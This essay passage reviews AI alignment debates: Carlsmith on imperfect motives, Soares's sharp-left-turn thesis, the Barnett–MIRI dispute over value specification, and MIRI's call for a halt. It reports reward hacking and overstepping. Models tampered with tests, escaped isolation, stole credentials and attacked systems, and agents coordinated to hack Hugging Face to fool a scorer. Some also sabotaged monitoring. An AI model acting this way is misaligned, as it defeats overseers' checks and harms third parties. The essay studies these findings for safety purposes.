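The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that an AI's imperfect motives may not be fatal in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shortly before he took a job at Anthropic. He grants that current methods will probably produce AIs with somewhat alien motives, and that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result would be nearly worthless to people. But he thinks developers shouldn't be trying to build an AI that they could trust with that much power. In his view, they need AIs that follow instructions and turn down chances to go rogue, such as chances to resist shutdown.

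The motives that matter here apply to actions rather than long-term results. An honest person avoids saying things that are lies, rather than calculating how to minimize the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith argues that such a motive can be slightly wrong without causing a disaster. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Schmonesty will restrain the AI as well as honesty would, unless the two differ in a situation where the AI could do serious harm.

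Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool image models, so the models evidently don't recognize cats as people do. They still classify most new pictures of cats correctly. Creating the most cat-like image possible would take a much more accurate concept of a cat, and he thinks pursuing a long-term goal to the limit is more like that. He also sees an advantage that AI training has over natural selection, because language models learn early in training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a motive.

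Carlsmith makes substantial concessions. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying. An AI must give a restraint enough weight to keep to it even when breaking it would help the AI get what it wants, but too much weight would make the AI uselessly cautious. People will want help with long projects, so some AIs will have to pursue long-term results, which will give those AIs some reason to seek power. The comparison with cat pictures holds only if the AI isn't behaving well just to mislead its testers. Carlsmith also says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous".

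Carlsmith is persuasive about AIs of intermediate ability, which can't easily take over the world and which he hopes to use for safety research. He also shows that strange motives don't automatically lead to catastrophe. But Soares is mainly worried about an AI that can search through every way around a restraint, and for that AI Carlsmith offers only the hope that the restraint is strong enough.

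Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well current models behave in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes gives a less comforting explanation for this in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. In an example with partly invented numbers, an untrained model has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof. Imitation raises this to 0.1%, training on people's ratings to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Imitation therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, while all the later training multiplies it by 300. People who act kindly in human writing usually aren't plotting betrayal, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either.

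However, training on checkable answers rewards success by any means, and Byrnes expects models to become less trustworthy as developers rely more on this training. He also expects a future kind of AI that doesn't imitate at all and gets its desires from a reward function, a piece of code that scores what it does. He says nobody knows how to write one that would make such an AI care about people. Still, he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky because he thinks programmers will get to choose an AI's innate drives directly and, like Carlsmith, he sees no compelling reason why a superintelligence must care only about results and not about how it acts.

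### What would change Soares's mind

Soares anticipated the complaint that no evidence could count against his view. In 2022 he wrote that he would not be reassured to find that language models can learn to answer moral questions as well as other questions. He expected AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. He wrote that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to think cleverer chimps would give up their hunger for the sake of genetic fitness.

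He also said that a technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. He could imagine AIs passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, which might also change his mind. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He admitted that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late, because most of the early evidence he expected was already available.

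Soares did not say what the thresholds were, only that he hoped to know them when he saw them. This makes his prediction hard for anyone else to test. It also means his supporters can't freely count bad behaviour by current models as evidence for it. Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment often learn from the bad cases and ignore the good ones. If we discount good behaviour before the turn, we should also discount bad behaviour unless it shows something about the mechanism.

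### Models that learned to cheat

The most relevant bad behaviour is reward hacking, where an AI gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as by tampering with the tests that check its code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, which Rogero (2026) wrote for MIRI, reviews the evidence. In 2025 Anthropic found that when a model learned to reward hack, it also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This is quite close to OpenMind's situation, because the model behaved well only where its developers had trained it to. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed worked better, but this remedy has gaps, and researchers don't understand well why it helps.

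In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic followed this up on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests of hacking ability, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score. But where it saw no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward, it appeared aligned. The team found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task.

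OpenAI's agents did something similar outside a simulation in July 2026. About 1,200 of them, working on a test of hacking ability, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation group METR. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. They joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help their collective research into cheating, and they generally tended to help one another.

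In the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to tamper with their own records always meant to fool the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. Wijk and colleagues warn that this model may have described the agents too charitably.

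Soares's last step predicts something like this. The agents knew about a restraint and set it aside because it stood in the way of a goal. But they showed little sign of doing so to survive, which is the reason he emphasizes. Some deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to get information for the others. An AI can sensibly sacrifice itself when others will carry on with the same project, so these sacrifices neither refute nor support his point about survival.

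The timing also fits his story poorly. OpenMind's system behaves well until its abilities leap forward. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for over two months while the company kept training them, which would have reinforced the habit. Qi and colleagues found that their model made no unauthorized attacks before it was trained on hackable environments. Both cases suggest that the aim went wrong during training, because developers rewarded what they could measure. This supports the broader claim that aiming is hard, but gives little support to the prediction that a well-aimed AI will later lose its aim.

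The model's restraint before that training is also some of the best evidence that good behaviour can hold up in a capable model. Other results support this. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model cheated least of those compared on impossible coding problems, though its rates were still 37.5% and 20% in the two versions of the test. On the overall trend, Rogero cites one study that found less reward hacking in more capable models and two that mostly found more. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. That result counts against Carlsmith's hopes, which depend on AIs following instructions reliably.

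A gradual trend in either direction would not show whether Soares is right, because he predicts a break at some higher level of ability. Good test results may also be weaker evidence of alignment than they seem. A researcher who helped train Anthropic's cheating model reported that its misalignment is very hard to detect with normal behavioural tests.

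## Whether choosing the target is the easier part, and where MIRI stands

Soares's thesis would be false if choosing a good target for an AI were harder than aiming it. In a footnote to his 2022 post, he explains why he thinks choosing is easier. He thinks people can specify a process for working out what they value, so nobody needs to write down the nature of goodness by hand, which he agrees would fail. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would aim an AI at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Someone who can't decide whether the suffering of fish matters could still ask the AI to act on whatever they would conclude under those conditions.

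Soares doesn't want the first AGI to attempt even this. He expects its developers to be under heavy time pressure, and he thinks extrapolated human values would be too difficult a goal for it. He would give it a simple, limited task that ends the immediate danger, and leave the larger question to people and institutions with time to answer it. He similarly said in his 2017 Google talk that developers should begin with limited goals instead of trying to solve all of morality first.

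This plan makes the target easier partly by moving difficulty into aiming. A task stays limited only if the AI does it without grabbing everything that might help and stops when it has finished, and Soares's example of the enchanted broom shows how hard that is to arrange. Soares counts this difficulty as part of aiming, so someone who counted "have little effect on anything else" as part of the target would find the target harder than he does.

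### Who decides, and by what procedure

Even a limited first task would give a few people enormous power. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Soares says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but doesn't expect one. He therefore thinks whoever has the AGI should end the danger without settling how the future goes. He says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to lock in their morals for all time, and that it would also be a tragedy if any modern society did so.

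Soares is fairly optimistic that humanity would find a fair process once the danger has passed. Scientists could take as long as they needed, and he thinks researchers have already made real progress on the question. He also expects people competent and sane enough to solve alignment to be more willing than most to give up control afterwards. He guesses that an AI extrapolating only his values would end up in nearly the same place as one extrapolating everyone's, perhaps because his extrapolated self would tell it to consult everyone.

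The point about time is good, though it applies only if the rescue succeeds. The point about character is much weaker. Soares bases it partly on the alignment researchers he knows, who take concern for all of humanity for granted. But executives or governments may give the orders instead, and once someone works out how to aim an AI, people without the inventor's scruples can use the method too.

A commenter objected that no procedure for extrapolating values is neutral, and compared values to train lines that share a track through the familiar stations and then separate. Different ways of extending a person's values agree about ordinary cases but disagree about strange ones, and people can choose between them only by using the values they already have. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the example of medical experiments on pigs. Two people could start from the same moral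 concepts, extend them in different but reasonable ways, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the experiments are acceptable.

Someone defending Soares replied that he meant a procedure that doesn't favour the operators' current opinions over other people's, or over what people would come to think, rather than a procedure free of values. The defender expected people to converge on questions like whether slavery is wrong, but saw no need for them to agree about chocolate and vanilla, because they can live differently in a universe with plenty of resources. The defender also compared morality to the rules of chess, which a person can be unsure of and then find out. The commenter answered that looking up the rules settles any question about chess, but learning every fact about fish might not settle whether to care about them.

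The commenter seems right that somebody has to choose the procedure and that the choice is partly moral. This counts against Soares's claim that even choosing the target is more a technical problem than a moral one. It counts less against his claim that choosing the target is the easier part, because several imperfect procedures might all lead to good outcomes. Soares's optimism depends on how many would, which is an open question.

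Another objection is that learning to aim AI before knowing of a good target would put people in more danger. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post made this argument against encouraging work on the diamond maximizer problem. Someone replied that developers who could aim an AI could at least give it modest goals and use AIs of roughly human ability to help with the rest of alignment. The first commenter expected people to keep trying more ambitious "limited" goals until one went wrong, and also thought that, at a given level of ability, an AI aimed at some real-world goal would be more dangerous than one with no particular aim.

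Soares's thesis doesn't rule out this objection, because people could still fail to solve the easier problem in time. Roko's complaint that hardly anyone works on choosing goals makes the objection more serious. But the objection is a reason to work on both problems, since an AI powerful enough to matter will steer towards something whether or not anyone has learned to aim it.

### Barnett's criticism

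In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had once considered choosing the target much harder than it now admitted. By his account, MIRI used to treat value identification as a hard and important problem, where value identification means specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as people would. He also argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already judge outcomes nearly as well as an average person. He concluded that MIRI should think alignment is easier than it used to think.

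Much of the argument that followed depended on distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse. In a story by Yudkowsky, a person wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. An AI *understands* the person's values if it can predict that this would horrify them. Its developers have *specified* those values if they have a function that they can apply to any outcome and that ranks a safe rescue above one with bad burns. The AI *cares* about the values if it uses that ranking to choose what to do.

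Barnett's claim was about specifying the target. He said repeatedly that MIRI had always expected a powerful AI to understand people, and that GPT-4's answers don't prove that it cares about them. But an AI that understands people might still lie or keep quiet, so its knowledge could be useless to its developers, whereas GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, and developers could build them into another system.

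His evidence from Soares's work is mixed. He quotes a line from Soares's paper *The value learning problem*, which MIRI first released as a technical report in 2015, saying that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". The rest of that paragraph explains that an AI might at first model a person as something simple and later as a mass of cells, atoms and quantum fields, and developers would have to keep track of the person's preferences throughout. This is the problem of finding diamond inside an AI's changing picture of physics, with a person in place of the diamond. Questioning a chatbot doesn't solve it. In the abstract, Soares also warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might not act on them, so he was already treating getting a machine to care about those intentions as a separate problem from getting it to understand them.

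The 2017 talk supports Barnett better. Soares said the first reason the enchanted broom floods the room is that its objective leaves out other things Mickey Mouse cares about. He also said that most of the crucial work lay in finding a good way for an AI to learn values and in connecting the resulting objective to the part of the system that picks actions. But in the same talk he said he couldn't aim an AI even at diamond, so he evidently thought that specifying values and aiming an AI at a target were both hard.

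Bensinger recalled that in 2014 MIRI used "value specification" to mean whatever would remain of alignment once developers could reliably build a diamond maximizer. He said it had seemed a "smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". His account supports both Barnett's point that MIRI saw a real difficulty here and Soares's claim that he has long thought it the smaller difficulty.

### The replies from MIRI

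Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the important task was getting values into an AI's preferences. Getting them into its predictions, he said, helped only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. A later reviewer of the dispute agreed with Barnett that many of the early replies attacked claims he hadn't made.

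After Barnett clarified what he meant, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment. He also asked what it added, since an AI could already ask a human its questions. Barnett replied by citing a page from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment. The page discusses a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return the universe's true value, and it says that having one would probably solve the whole problem.

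That passage is awkward for Bensinger, but the function it describes would have to do far more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 judged short written descriptions, and somebody had to decide what to put in them. A plan to cure a disease could sound excellent in a paragraph that left out its side effects.

Soares also replied that Barnett had misunderstood his past arguments, and cited the abstract of his own paper. When Barnett pressed him, he denied that ordinary people can directly pick out concepts that are safe for a superintelligence to optimize, though he thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly. As a rough test, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with something like coherent extrapolated volition. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. He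 pointed out that Yudkowsky himself sets a much lower bar, asking only for an AI that isn't almost certain to kill everyone.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, asked what Barnett would do with the function. Barnett's rough plan was to have one model judge outcomes and to use its verdicts as the reward for training a more capable agent. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working, provided that developers also solved inner alignment, so that the agent pursued what the first model rewarded. Kokotajlo thought this condition sounded like basically the whole alignment problem. He also imagined the agent coming across harmful text that the judge mistakenly scored highly. An agent whose goal was to get high scores from the judge would produce that text, even after training had ended.

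Barnett has the stronger historical argument, at least about the 2017 talk. Bensinger granted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early. But Barnett's conclusion does little to weaken Soares's thesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aiming accounts for 80 units of difficulty and specifying values for 20. If language models reduce the 20 to 5, the total falls from 100 to 85, so alignment has become easier, as Barnett says. But aiming now accounts for 94% of the remaining difficulty, up from 80%.

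Evidence that aiming itself has become easier would weaken the thesis more. Barnett moved towards this argument when he restated his view a year later. He conceded that he had worded the original carelessly, and stressed that language models usually do what their users mean, unlike the rigidly literal AIs that people worried about around 2015. This is a fair point about everyday use, but one commenter, who accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, said the problem had always been to make powerful AIs care *robustly*, even under much more pressure to get results. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, knowing that it was unethical, illustrate the difference.

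### From "Friendly AI" to a call for a halt

MIRI originally called its subject "Friendly AI". Bensinger recalls that the term was meant to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and aimable, but it sounded as if it meant only giving AIs good values. MIRI therefore worked with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, to introduce "AI alignment" as a more neutral name. According to Bensinger, Russell and later the researcher Paul Christiano meant something else by "alignment", and the word came to refer mainly to an AI's intentions. If his memory is accurate, MIRI was trying to correct the impression that the problem is mostly about values long before Soares wrote his 2023 post.

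From 2013 MIRI concentrated on the mathematical foundations of agents, and between 2017 and 2020 it focused mostly on a new, more engineering-heavy line of research. In 2024 it made policy and communications its top priority. The objective, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book that argued for a halt and was written for the general public. That November MIRI's governance team proposed an international agreement that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

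MIRI now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) wrote that if anyone builds a superhuman AI "using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe". MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), from June, reports an op-ed calling on the US government to lead a global halt. It also reports that Soares took part in a public debate whose host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, ended by endorsing a treaty to ban superintelligence.

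In the 2022 post about fingerprints, Soares expected a small group to align the first AGI and use it to end the danger, because he thought bringing all the relevant work under one global project was unattainable. MIRI now asks governments to end the danger themselves through the halt, before anyone has an aligned AI. This plan could work even if nobody learns to aim an AI in time, but it needs more international cooperation than Soares then thought possible.

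### What the thesis adds to the case for a halt

Companies and governments often defend building advanced AI quickly by saying that someone worse would otherwise build it first. This defence fails if, as Soares argued in 2017, well-meaning developers couldn't get good results either. The "anyone" in the title of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is meant to include those developers.

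The argument for a halt also depends on several premises that aren't part of the thesis. One is that an AI that isn't properly aimed would be catastrophic, not just unreliable. Carlsmith disputes this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Another is that developers will reach superintelligence before they learn to aim it, and can't safely use weaker AIs to catch up. Governments must also be able to enforce a halt everywhere, and researchers must be able to use the extra time well.

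The argument also assumes that better training won't be enough. A critic of the book cited Christiano's objection that AI training is more like animal breeding than natural selection, because people shape it deliberately. Christiano thought that humans carefully bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, and that the method might keep working far beyond current human abilities. A MIRI staff member, speaking personally, replied that tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection never worked against the colour. Developers similarly shape only the behaviour they test, and other traits may turn out in ways nobody notices until they matter.

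The critic replied that neural networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their training, so the untested traits won't vary as freely as the example suggests. The difficulty would then be finding training data whose simplest pattern is the one developers want. The staff member agreed that this tendency is real and gives some hope, but didn't think it was strong enough to solve the problem. The reply matters for the halt because, if the critic is right, developers might learn to choose better data through trial and error. That approach is much less promising if aiming needs a theory of minds that doesn't exist yet.

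When Bensinger asked Soares what progress would impress him, one thing he named was understanding AI models well enough to predict the abilities and quirks of the next generation before anyone runs it, though he warned that such knowledge might make AIs more capable before it made them safer. A simple theory of "aimable cognition" would also impress him, but he mostly doubted there was time to develop one. Asked whether technical research or policy is more useful, he said people need both. To get the research done, he suggested working towards uploads, which are human minds running on computers.
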